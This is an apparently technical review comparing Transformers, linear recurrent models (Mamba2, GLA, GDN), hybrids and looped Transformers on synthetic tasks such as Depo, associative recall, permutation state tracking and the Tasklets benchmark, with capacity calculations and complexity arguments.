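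Allen-Zhu concludes that the convolution contributes more to Mamba2's performance than the state-space design does. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Mamba2's components other than the convolution and fading memory seem to add little once GLA has a convolution too. GLA's memory also fades, so a comparison with GLA can't measure how much fading helps. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) started from plain linear attention, which has no fading, and added Mamba2's components one at a time. Fading helped most and the convolution came second. A convolution over only two tokens provided most of the benefit.

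Experiments on associative recall show that Mamba's convolution links each key to its value. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) tested one-layer Mamba models on recalling 16 key-value pairs. Without the convolution, accuracy dropped from 100% to about 6%, or one in 16. The models still stored the 16 values but not which key each belonged to, so they picked among the values at random.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports a conflicting result, in which a one-layer Mamba without the convolution still solved the task 98% of the time. One important difference is that the first experiment removed components cumulatively, so the model had already lost its fading and its output gate before it lost the convolution. Tuning may also matter, since *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) points out that well-chosen learning rates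 can restore much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. The convolution may therefore only make recall easier for Mamba to learn.

A single attention layer needs the convolution more. In the same 2025 experiments, one-layer attention solved the recall task 2% of the time without a convolution and 99% of the time with one on its keys or values. A convolution on the queries alone made no difference, because the link between neighbouring tokens has to be in the keys or values that the layer stores. The first comparison in Part 4.1 therefore put both the Transformer and GLA at a disadvantage.

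### The ranking with Canon layers in every model

For the controlled comparison, Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the full set of Canon layers. The linear models kept their own convolution at point B. One of the two Transformers used RoPE on a quarter of its dimensions, and the other had no position encoding.

| Skill | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Depo | Both Transformers far ahead of Mamba2, GLA and GDN |
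| Reasoning breadth | Brevo | GDN level with or slightly ahead of the Transformers and GLA; Mamba2 behind |
| Knowledge capacity | Capo | All three linear models about 40% ahead of the Transformers |
| Knowledge manipulation | Mano | Mamba2, GDN and the Transformers about level; GLA behind |
| Grammar | Lano | RoPE Transformer ahead; the other four about level |

The Transformers handled twice as many hops as the linear models on Depo1 (eight against four) and up to four times as many on Depo2 (16 against four). These ratios are rough because neither the linear models' four hops nor the Transformers' 16 is a measured limit. The linear models got meaningful scores only on the easier versions of Depo, whose questions stop at four hops, and Depo2 has no questions beyond 16. The firmer finding is that the Transformers learned the deep questions on the harder versions, while linear models trained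 on the same data mostly didn't.

The uncontrolled comparison hid most of this gap because a plain Transformer also reaches only about four hops, similar to linear models that already had a convolution. Adding Canon layers to every model improved the Transformers much more than it improved GDN.

Allen-Zhu attributes the linear models' lead in stored knowledge to their recurrent structure, which suits associative memory. MLP size can't explain the lead, because GLA and the Transformer split their parameters between the sequence mixer and the MLP in the same way. But like the other differences on Capo, the 40% lead may reflect faster learning more than a larger final capacity.

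The three linear models also performed similarly to one another. GLA with Canon layers could achieve most of what Mamba2 and GDN did. Part 4.2 tests this finding at much larger scale with improved versions called GLA5 and GDN2. None of the five tasks directly tests state tracking, a skill often associated with recurrent models.

### Is the recurrent memory large enough?

The obvious explanation for the gap in depth is that a fixed-size memory can't hold the whole list of links. Allen-Zhu rejects it with a short calculation. A Depo2 problem with N = 75 has 75 links and therefore 150 names. If there are V possible names, the list takes at most 2N log₂ V bits to write down. With V = 2,500, that is 150 × 11.3, or just under 1,700 bits. The 12-layer Mamba2 model has a memory of 12 × 128 × 768 numbers, about 1.2 million, so it would need to store less than 0.002 bits in each. (The figure of 2,500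 names fits Depo1 better. Depo2's naming rule allows 4⁵ + 4⁶ + 4⁷ = 21,504 names, which raises the total to about 2,160 bits and doesn't affect the conclusion.)

But counting bits overstates how much a model can retrieve, because pairs with overlapping keys interfere. Each key in this Mamba2 model has 64 numbers, so the keys for 75 links can't all be perpendicular.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured how much of the memory is usable. Models trained specifically on recall could retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers in memory when the vocabulary had 8,192 symbols, and about one for every 36 when it had 32,768. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew, as one would expect if the pairs interfered with one another. The total size of the memory mattered more than how the model divided it into heads. At one pair per 36 numbers, a single layer of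 the Mamba2 model, whose memory holds 98,304 numbers, would have room for about 2,700 pairs.

That estimate extrapolates from memories of at most 4,096 numbers, and it assumes that Mamba2 uses its memory as well as linear attention does. *Direct access attention* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It compared linear attention with a selective state-space model, the family that Mamba2 belongs to, giving each a memory of 8,448 numbers. Linear attention had perfect accuracy up to 64 pairs, then fell to 65% at 256 pairs and 34% at 512. The state-space model was nearly perfect at 32 pairs but at chance from 64 pairs onward. It had 9% fewer parameters, but that difference seems too small to explain the drop.

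Even at a rate of 32 pairs per 8,448 numbers of memory, a Mamba2 layer would have room for about 370 pairs. That is about five times the 75 links in the smallest Depo2 setting, but only about the same as the 375 links in the largest Depo1 setting. Memory size therefore probably doesn't explain the failures on Depo2, but it is harder to rule out for the longest lists in Depo1.

Two other results in Part 4.1 suggest that memory size is not the main limit. A single-layer Mamba2 model trained only on one-hop questions did well. And GLA, whose memory was a third smaller than GDN's at this width, matched GDN on depth once both had Canon layers.

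### How errors multiply along a chain

Allen-Zhu instead blames errors in storing and retrieving the links. On the easier version of Depo2, the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one- and two-hop questions, despite long training. Transformers with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect on both. An error rate that hardly matters for one lookup can ruin a long chain, because each hop starts from the result of the one before.

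As an illustration, assume that each hop succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. A chain of k hops then succeeds with probability 0.95ᵏ:

| Accuracy per hop (assumed) | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Pointer doubling takes fewer rounds but wouldn't avoid the problem, because the 16-hop answer still depends on all 16 links. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) observed a mild version of this effect in Transformers that answered questions of up to four hops. Accuracy at four hops was 99.1% in one setting, "consistent with a multiplicative compounding of errors across hops".

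Errors compounding from hop to hop can't alone explain the scores on the harder versions of Depo. A linear model with 95% accuracy per hop should still get about two thirds of the eight-hop questions right. For eight-hop accuracy to fall to 5%, each hop would have to fail almost a third of the time. The errors probably do more harm during training, when the model has to learn each longer chain by building on shorter ones.

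The Brevo results are harder to fit to this diagnosis. GDN did at least as well as the Transformers there. This is surprising because one wrong node spoils a whole answer, so a model that retrieves links unreliably should do badly. Perhaps unreliable retrieval does less harm on Brevo because the nodes already written help with the rest of the answer. Whatever the reason, the linear models' weakness seems to lie more in long chains of steps that they don't write out than in retrieval itself.

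Accuracy also can't show which step fails. Allen-Zhu acknowledges in Part 4.2 that a linear model might fail to store a fact in its memory, or might store it and fail to read it back. To distinguish the two, researchers could train a simple classifier to recover each link from the memory state just before the first question. If the classifier recovered the links almost perfectly while the model still answered wrongly, the problem would be in reading the memory.

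### Searching by content

Independent theory suggests why attention makes the lookup itself easier. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) separates two jobs that a sequence model has to do: combining pieces of information that are a fixed distance apart, and finding an earlier item by its content, wherever it is. It analyses both in prediction problems where the model has to learn a hidden rule from the sequence and apply it to the right earlier input.

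A convolution efficiently retrieves items at a fixed distance. In one experiment, the smallest Transformer to reach a high score used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba2 model to do so. Transformers have the advantage in finding items by content. To pick out one of R candidates, standard softmax attention, which uses an exponential, needs a width that grows only with log R. The state-space models analysed need a recurrent state that grows almost in proportion to R, because they have to keep the candidates distinct in memory. Linear attention, which lacks the exponential, can't approach the best possible predictions at any fixed depth, however wide it is.

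Arda and colleagues then trained two-layer Transformers and Mamba2 models with R between 8 and 128. The width a Transformer needed for a high score stayed between 10 and 24, while the state size Mamba2 needed grew rapidly.

This division of labour fits the results in Part 4.1 well. Canon layers make the architectures equally good at combining neighbouring tokens, but every hop in Depo also requires a search by content, which a convolution can't do. The theorem doesn't rule out a linear model solving Depo, because it requires a state of roughly R numbers and even the longest Depo list has only 375 nodes. Both the theorem and the capacity measurements therefore allow for a solution that training fails to find.

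*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou et al., 2026) found a similar failure in models of about 150 million parameters. The models read 200 tokens followed by a query token, and had to output the position where the query token had appeared. The paper calls this a two-hop task, although the second step only turns a location into a symbol and doesn't follow another link. A RoPE Transformer learned the task from about 7 million examples. Mamba and Mamba2 had not learned it after 20 million, even with larger states.

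However, the state-space models were ahead early on. A tenth of the way through training, they could already answer for tokens near the beginning and end of the sequence, while the Transformer was still near chance. The Transformer then learned all positions almost at once. Comparing the architectures before then would have reversed their ranking, so even a clean synthetic task ranks them only for a particular amount of training.

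*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* also points to training as a factor. It describes an "interference wall" in the recall of fixed-state models and a training curriculum that breaks it. In its tests at equal state size, memory updates related to GDN's beat a simpler version of the same model but had no general advantage over Mamba2, much as GDN had none on Depo.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

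If attention is better at searching and recurrent layers need less compute on long texts, it makes sense to use both, as many recent models do. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba2 layers in parallel, and Qwen3-Next alternates attention with GDN.

Allen-Zhu left such hybrids out of Part 4.1 because a combined score can hide what each component contributes (attention could compensate for Mamba2's weak reasoning, for example) and because hybrids are most useful on very long texts, which the five tasks don't include. Part 4.1 still recommends hybrids as the most practical option until linear models retrieve more reliably. In the suggested design, attention over a sliding window of recent tokens does the deep reasoning, and recurrent layers compress the rest of the text.

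Part 4.1 lists the benefit of hybrids among its results, but this is an inference, because the paper trained no hybrids. Window size would also matter. The 125 links of the largest Depo2 problems take up at least 1,250 tokens, so a 500-token window would cover less than half of the list at a time.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained hybrids with alternating blocks and with parallel blocks. In one task, the model had to find a two-token sequence in a text of up to 100 tokens and copy the three tokens that followed. Hybrids learned this fastest, with about a tenth of the data that the pure state-space models needed. Even one attention block after every four Mamba blocks brought a large improvement. When hybrids that had learned the task on these texts were given longer ones, their accuracy dropped only at around 1,000 tokens.

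Short convolutions may confound this comparison too, because standard Mamba blocks contain one and the Transformers were plain RoPE and NoPE models. Some of the hybrids' lead over the RoPE Transformer could therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens rather than from recurrence. A Transformer with Canon layers would be the right baseline. On the position task, the hybrids needed about 12 million examples, many more than the RoPE Transformer, and adding attention blocks narrowed the gap.

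Theory suggests that a small amount of attention may not be enough for multi-step lookups. Peng and colleagues' argument implies that a single attention layer needs a size that grows as n log n to perform two lookups in tables of n entries. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a lower bound of order √n when recurrent layers surround that attention layer. The recurrent layers may therefore reduce the required size, but it still grows with n, and whether √n is enough is an open question. The paper also proposes a block that performs several retrievals in succession, and proves that it can follow a chain of m functions with a width that grows only with m.

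There is little evidence from real text about how well hybrids do multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu reports in Part 4.2 that exploratory hybrids did not reliably learn the two-hop birth-year test. These hybrids used alternating layers, parallel branches or learned gates, with several proportions of attention, but the paper gives no scores. Most of the pure Transformers were also close to guessing on this test, so the result doesn't show that hybrids are worse. Full-size Depo would be more informative because Transformers with Canon layers can learn it. Replacing their attention layers with recurrent ones a few at a time would show how much attention a 16-hop chain needs.

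## Do other synthetic tasks rank architectures the same way?

On Depo, Transformers with Canon layers far outperform every linear recurrent model. The ranking is very different on another group of puzzles also built on permutations, where Transformers and the usual linear models fail but the much older LSTM does well.

### Two tasks built on permutations

Depo shows the model one large permutation, written out as links, and asks where a node leads after k hops. In state tracking, the model reads a long series of small permutations and has to apply each one to a running state. The shell game is an everyday version. Suppose five cups in a row cover the balls A to E, and the text lists three swaps by position:

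| Update | Order of the balls afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D E C B A |

The order of the updates matters. Applying the first two swaps in reverse order gives the row E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

Depo requires a model to store more information but follow fewer steps than the ball-swapping task. The longest Depo list takes about 3,200 bits to describe, but no question on it needs more than eight hops. The order of five balls takes less than seven bits to store, since there are only 120 possible orders, but a text may contain a hundred or more swaps, and the answer can depend on all of them.

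### Why composing permutations is thought to need more depth

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, set out why this should be hard for a Transformer. They use two sets of permutations. S5 contains all 120 rearrangements of five items, and A5 contains the 60 that take an even number of swaps. The argument has three steps:

1. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can do everything that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can do, provided that the bits in each stored number grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Computer scientists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.
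2. Composing permutations from A5 or S5 is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits get deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington proved this in 1989.
3. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Transformer of fixed depth can compose these permutations correctly at every length.

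A5 is the smallest set of permutations that can't be broken down into parts in which order doesn't matter. Smaller sets can be, which makes them easier. Addition modulo 10 is easier still, since a model only has to count how often each digit occurs.

The paper's new theorem extends the limit to linear recurrent models such as Mamba. These models multiply their state by a matrix at every token, and in Mamba, Mamba2 and GLA that matrix is diagonal, so it only rescales each coordinate. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order, and their product is easy to compute in parallel, which keeps the whole model within TC⁰. In theory, Mamba is therefore no better than a Transformer at this task, even though it carries a state from token to token.

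Like the depth bounds discussed earlier, the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out success on 128 updates. Combining neighbouring permutations in pairs reduces 128 of them to one in seven rounds, much as in pointer doubling. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that Transformers trained on the task learn something close to this. Some models first work out whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers. This doesn't help on A5, where the number is always even.

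Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested the prediction by measuring how many layers a model needs to exceed 90% accuracy as the sequences get longer. They compared A5 with two easier groups that also have 60 elements. A nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length. Transformers, Mamba and S4 (an older state-space model) needed more layers for longer sequences whenever the order of multiplication mattered, and the Transformer needed at least as many as the other two. They needed more layers even for a group that TC⁰ circuits can handle, so either these architectures can represent less than TC⁰ allows, or training fails to find the solution.

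A model can also get past the limit by writing down the state as it goes, but not reliably. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models reasoned in writing about five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Three models got all five right, and five got at most one right.

### Reflections in the memory update

The simplest state-tracking problem is parity, which means determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent model can solve it with a single number that it multiplies by −1 at every 1. The standard linear models can't do this because the eigenvalues of their update matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks particular directions) lie between 0 and 1. On a long run of 1s, their memory settles or drifts steadily, while the right answer keeps alternating. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues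 (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that no linear model with only non-negative real eigenvalues can compute parity at every length with finite precision.

DeltaNet, which is GDN without the fading, multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ, where k is the current key and β lies between 0 and 1. Their remedy is simply to let β go up to 2. Suppose the memory holds two numbers (a, b) and the key is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, both numbers become their average, (a + b)/2, and the difference between them is lost. With β = 2, the result is (b, a), so the two numbers are swapped. A matrix that reflects the memory in this way is called a Householder matrix.

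Allowing negative eigenvalues needs no extra computation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it raised DeltaNet's parity score from 0.02 to 1.00 and Mamba's from 0 to 1.00, on sequences up to six times as long as those in training. A one-layer DeltaNet fully learned S5 when each input swapped at most two items. When the inputs could be any permutation in S5, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30, which was within the training length. Rearranging five items can take four swaps, but a single reflection can make only one. Mamba did badly on S5 with or without negative eigenvalues because its matrix was diagonal in both cases.

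Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore apply several reflections per token. With n reflections, one layer can handle any permutation that moves up to n + 1 items, so S5 requires four reflections. However, the recurrence takes n times as long to compute. They also prove that two layers with one reflection each can represent permutations of three items, but in their experiments DeltaNet needed three layers to learn them.

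The newest state-space models still have this weakness. Mamba-3, published in 2026, has a diagonal update matrix. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) adds a reflection to it and gets better results than standard Mamba-3 on tasks where order matters, including a shell game with irregular timing.

### Recall and state tracking in the same experiment

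Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained small models on both skills, with every problem written as a short program. For state tracking, the program repeatedly reassigns five variables, and the model then has to give the value of one. For recall, the program lists up to 128 bits, and the model has to give one of them. A third task combines the two by shuffling five pointers and having the model look up the bit that one of them ends up pointing to. The table gives results for the longest programs, with approximate scores for guessing in the first column.

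| Task (guessing) | Transformer | GDN | Hybrid | GDN without negative eigenvalues | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking (20%) | Poor | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | 22% | 36% |
| Recall (50%) | Near-perfect | 68% | Perfect | 67% | Perfect |
| Combined (50%) | Poor | Poor | Near-perfect | Poor | 57% |

The Transformer and GDN swap ranks between the first two rows, but only if GDN allows negative eigenvalues. Without them, GDN is worse than the Transformer at recall and no better than guessing at state tracking. Merrill, Li and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve the combined task at any length, while neither pure design can (for the Transformer, this again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). During training, the programs revealed some of the intermediate states, which helped all the models.

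Allowing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference on real text. Merrill, Li and colleagues pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted benchmark answers, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Removing negative eigenvalues changed the hybrid's average from 0.669 to 0.667 and pure GDN's from 0.677 to 0.674. Grazzi and colleagues also found little change in general performance, although DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics improved when negative eigenvalues were allowed.

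The synthetic result could still be accurate for the skill it tests, if few tokens in real text need that skill. But a large gap between architectures on A5 or S5 is no reason to expect a large gap in ordinary language modelling.

### Tasklets: 24 architectures on 16 tasks

Zuhri and colleagues made the widest comparison. Their benchmark, Tasklets, collects 16 tasks, several from a suite called MAD, that earlier papers had used to introduce new architectures. They tested four kinds of softmax attention, six "delta-rule" models (which correct their memory as DeltaNet does), ten diagonal linear models, two nonlinear recurrent networks (the LSTM and the similar GRU) and two hybrids.

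| Capability | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Many queries; with distractors; with keys of several tokens | Attention best, some delta-rule models close behind, LSTM and GRU poor |
| Copying | Whole sequence; reversed; skipping distractors | Transformer and several delta-rule models ahead of state-space models, LSTM and GRU |
| Memorisation | 10,000 fixed key-value pairs | Almost all do well |
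| Counting | Counting tokens; sorting them by frequency | Hard for almost all, especially sorting |
| Stacks | One stack; four stacks | Most manage one, results vary on four |
| Formal languages | Matching brackets; equal blocks of a, b and c; recalling the last value written | Most do well |
| State tracking | Addition modulo 10; composing A5 permutations | LSTM and GRU well ahead, attention and linear models near zero |

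Each task has 100,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. Most models have two layers and a width of 64, while Mamba, Mamba2, the LSTM and the GRU have four layers. Training lasts up to 12,500 steps of 128 examples, so a full run goes through the data 16 times, but Depo never repeats a problem. Zuhri and colleagues tried three learning rates with one random seed and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. The 1,152 runs took about 134 hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

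The near-zero scores on state tracking are less conclusive than they look. On most tasks, an answer counts only if every position is right. The A5 task asks for the running result after each of 128 permutations, so a model that got the first 100 right and the rest wrong would score zero. A model with 99% accuracy at each position and independent errors would get only 28% of the sequences right. The Transformer may also be too shallow for this task, since it has only two layers and combining 128 permutations in pairs takes seven rounds.

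Complexity theory also can't explain all of the failures. A fixed-depth circuit can do addition modulo 10, so theory doesn't rule out a Transformer learning it at this length, but the attention models still scored near zero. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal had found that Transformers needed growing depth only when order mattered. The difference is most likely due to the long sequences, strict scoring and short training.

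The linear models' results depend on their settings. Zuhri and colleagues ran a gated version of DeltaProduct with two reflections per token and no negative eigenvalues. Two reflections are enough for A5, because its permutations combine like the rotations of an icosahedron, and any three-dimensional rotation is two reflections in a row. But a layer can make a true reflection only with negative eigenvalues. Without them, each update matrix either leaves the old memory unchanged or shrinks at least part of it, so it can't simply rearrange what is stored. The low score is fair for the default settings, but it doesn't contradict the near-perfect state tracking in *Olmo Hybrid*.

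The recall scores have similar complications. GDN stores 2,048 numbers per layer here, GLA 1,024 and the GRU only 64. Earlier measurements of linear attention suggested that a memory holds about one pair for every 32 numbers. At that rate, a GDN layer has room for 64 pairs, the number in the main recall task, and a GLA layer has room for 32. The delta-rule models also have short convolutions, which GLA and the Transformer lack. Part of their lead over GLA may therefore come from the larger memory and the convolutions.

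### Do recall and copying predict performance on real text?

Arora and colleagues found that differences in recall explain most of the gap between attention and gated convolutions on real text, and their many-query recall task reproduced that gap. If recall matters that much, attention should also have an advantage on tests that require retrieving facts from a supplied document.

Grazzi and colleagues list scores from an earlier study for four 1.3-billion-parameter models, all trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama. The first column shows the average score on six standard benchmarks, and the other three show scores on tests of retrieving information from a document.

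| Model | Average | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.9 | 66.6 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| DeltaNet | 51.6 | 49.5 | 17.2 | 37.4 |
| GLA | 51.0 | 50.6 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Mamba | 50.0 | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.2 |

The averages are almost equal, but the Transformer leads by at least 16 points on SWDE, twice the 8-point spread that Allen-Zhu found between identical designs. On FDA, its lead over Mamba is clear, but its lead over GLA is within the noise. All three linear models beat it on SQuAD. The link between synthetic recall and real text is therefore strong for some kinds of document and absent for others.

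GLA is slightly ahead of DeltaNet on all three document tests, so the advantage of the delta rule doesn't show up there. A synthetic test can apparently predict the large difference between attention and fixed-size memory but still be misleading about the smaller differences among linear models.

Copying became a standard test through the work of Jelassi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper argued that Transformers copy better than state-space models. In theory, a fixed-size memory can't hold text beyond a certain length, but the texts in Tasklets are well below that limit. Each has 128 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 292 symbols, or about 1,050 bits, while GDN's two layers store 4,096 numbers. If linear models fail to copy texts this short, the problem is how they store and retrieve the tokens, as it seemed to be on Depo2.

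Later experiments support the ranking and help explain it. In a copying task, Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that when the query came before the text instead of after it, the model could ignore whatever didn't match rather than having to remember everything, and Mamba2 did better on texts longer than those in training. Enlarging the state of Mamba and Mamba2 also helped, but they still learned more slowly than a RoPE Transformer.

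*CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) found a similar ranking with a different suite of 14 tasks and models of 1,000 to 100,000 parameters. Transformers made no errors on copying or on continuing a repeated sequence. Mamba did slightly worse, and the gap was larger on the harder versions. The LSTM's error rate was 57% on the easier copying task and 84% on the harder one. Unlike Tasklets, *CogScale* ran every setting with ten random seeds, but these comparisons use only the best run for each architecture.

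### The dispute over shallow tasks

Allen-Zhu excluded recall and copying from Part 4.1 as too shallow. A task can't rank architectures if every serious design scores close to 100% on it. The memorisation task in Tasklets has this problem, and Zuhri and colleagues themselves treat it as a sanity check.

They argue that simple tasks work like unit tests in software, which check one component at a time. When a model fails at eight hops, it may have confused the two ends of a link, lost a link from memory, retrieved the wrong one or never learned to chain lookups. A failure at recall has fewer possible causes. The recall experiments on Mamba's convolution, for instance, showed that the model had kept the values but lost their links to the keys, which an eight-hop score could not have shown.

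A simple task can also be demanding if the scoring is strict. The main recall task in Tasklets has 32 queries per text, and a model must answer all of them correctly. If errors are independent, a model that scores 90% answers about 99.7% of individual queries correctly, and 16 lookups in a row would all succeed about 95% of the time.

The argument for simple tasks also has a limit here, because good recall in one layer is evidently not enough for long chains. Some delta-rule models come close to attention on recall in Tasklets, but GDN, the best known of them, is far behind Transformers on deep questions in Depo. Depo's longer lists and names may make each lookup harder, or the models may have trouble learning to combine lookups across layers. Depo's one-hop questions test recall with the same lists and names, and the linear models struggled to reach 99% on them. This suggests that at least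 part of the problem lies in the single lookup.

Reporting both is therefore better than choosing one. The deep task shows whether a weakness matters for reasoning, and the simple one helps to locate it. State tracking is neither clearly simple nor clearly deep, because its difficulty grows from trivial at one update to nontrivial at 128. Of the tasks in Part 4.1, Mano comes closest to it, because evaluating long nested formulas is also among the hardest problems in NC¹. But Mano's expressions have at most 16 operations, and Mamba2, GDN and the Transformers scored about the same on them.

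### Which rankings agree and which reverse

Most of the differences between suites follow from how much a model has to store and how many dependent steps it has to take.

| Task | Information to store | Dependent steps | Best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and copying (Tasklets) | Up to about 1,050 bits | 1 per answer | Attention, with some delta-rule models close |
| Depo1, largest setting | About 3,200 bits | Up to 8 | Transformers with Canon layers |
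| A5 (Tasklets) | About 6 bits | 128 | LSTM and GRU |
| Pointers and bits (*Olmo Hybrid*) | About 160 bits | Up to 128 | Hybrid with negative eigenvalues |

Attention outperforms Mamba and Mamba2 in every suite that tests retrieval. Several independent groups built these suites, so this part of Allen-Zhu's ranking is well supported. The order reverses on tasks that apply many updates to a tiny state, because a recurrent network can apply each update as it arrives, while a Transformer has to combine them within a fixed number of layers. Among linear recurrent models, only those with suitable update matrices benefit. Nonlinear recurrent networks benefit most, but they are slow to train on long texts because they have to compute their steps one after another.

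The order among the linear models is less settled. Models that use the delta rule do better in Tasklets, while in Part 4.1 GLA, Mamba2 and GDN reached similar depth once all three had Canon layers. The convolutions and memory sizes in Tasklets may explain much of this disagreement. Tasklets also doesn't include a Transformer with Canon layers, which was the strongest design on Depo.

None of these other suites tests whether a model can follow a long chain of links through a text. They confirm that attention is better at single lookups, but the evidence that this leads to a two- to fourfold advantage in reasoning depth comes mainly from Allen-Zhu.

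## Does applying the same layers repeatedly increase reasoning depth?

A looped Transformer, which some papers call a recurrent-depth Transformer, applies one block of layers several times, each time feeding the block's output back in as its input. A block of k layers applied L times does as much computation as a model with kL layers but stores only k layers of weights. If a lack of depth limits how many hops a model can follow, looping could let it follow more hops without adding parameters.

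Researchers compare a looped model, which applies the same k layers L times, with two ordinary models. One has only k layers and applies them once, so it has the same number of parameters but is L times shallower. The other has kL layers with separate weights, so it matches the looped model in depth and computation but has roughly L times as many parameters. This deeper model can represent anything the looped one can, because its groups of layers could all have the same weights. If it still does worse on a task, training failed to find a solution that the model could represent.

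Following links shows why sharing weights might make learning easier. Suppose a model is given the Depo list 3 2 5 4 1 6 2 5 4 1 6 3 and must find where node 4 leads in three hops. Each pass through a block can find the link that begins with the current node and move to the node at its other end. The first pass uses the link 4 1 to reach 1, the second uses 1 6 to reach 6, and the third uses 6 3 to reach the answer, 3. A looped model has to learn this lookup only once, and practice on any hop improves all of them, whereas an ordinary Transformer has to learn it again in every group of layers that makes a hop.

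### Addition, k-hop induction and school mathematics

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared looped models with both kinds of ordinary model on three generated tasks. The first was adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second was the k-hop induction heads task on strings of 256 letters. The third was a simplified form of school mathematics that involved evaluating a set of formulas that depended on one another. The models answered without writing any intermediate steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for a block of two layers.

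| Task | 2 layers, applied once | 2 layers, looped | Same depth, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 38.8 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| 32-hop induction | 59.4 | 99.8 (3 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| School mathematics | 54.0 | 73.6 (4 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

Even a single layer improved from 0.0% to 99.6% accuracy on the longest sums when it was looped 12 times, so depth matters more than parameter count on these tasks.

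These tasks are less useful for comparing looped models with ordinary models of the same depth. Both kinds of model score close to 100% on the first two tasks, which leaves little room for a difference. The mathematics problems hardly require eight layers, since a model with four layers applied once already scores 71.3%.

### Stored knowledge and how models use it

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used harder problems in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. While developing Ouro, a family of looped language models, they wanted to know whether looping helps a model store more facts or make better use of the facts it has.

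Looping did not increase storage capacity on Capo, the invented-biography task. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without four loops. Each biography appeared 1,000 times in training, rather than 100 as in Part 4.1, so this result concerns final capacity and doesn't rule out a difference in how quickly models learn facts.

Looping made a large difference on Mano, the modular arithmetic task. The table shows percent accuracy on the longest expressions for the best of three random seeds.

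| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, applied once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The last four models are equally deep. At 24 operations, three layers looped four times scored 92.2%, while 12 separate layers, with four times as many layer weights, scored 34.8%. The larger model could represent the same solution, so it must have failed to learn it. Looping six layers twice gave no such advantage, which suggests that the benefit depends on reusing the weights several times.

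Zhu and colleagues also trained models on Yao and colleagues' three-hop questions about invented people. A six-layer model learned the task from fewer distinct questions when it looped, and four loops helped more than two. With 120,000 questions, a model with 24 separate layers did no better than six layers applied once, but this comparison is less reliable because Zhu and colleagues suggest that chance or insufficient tuning may explain the result.

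### A looped model on Depo

Sesodia and colleagues built a small version of Depo to test looping directly on link-following. They compared four layers looped eight times (3.2 million parameters) with 32 separate layers (25.7 million). Both took the same time to train. They counted a run as a success if its accuracy reached 80% at every hop count from 1 to 15 on a 16-node cycle.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model succeeded with all five seeds, and no ordinary model of any depth from 2 to 32 layers succeeded. But that rate was chosen for the looped model. At 0.0003, the ordinary 32-layer model succeeded with four of five seeds and the looped model with all five. At 0.0001, each succeeded with one seed. The looped model therefore learns the task over a wider range of learning rates, but the ordinary model does nearly as well when its learning rate is tuned.

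Sesodia and colleagues also initialised the output weights of attention and the MLP to zero in the looped model, but to the usual random values in the ordinary one. With zero weights, each block initially leaves its input unchanged, which helps to stabilise a deep network. Part of the looped model's advantage at the higher learning rate could therefore come from its starting weights.

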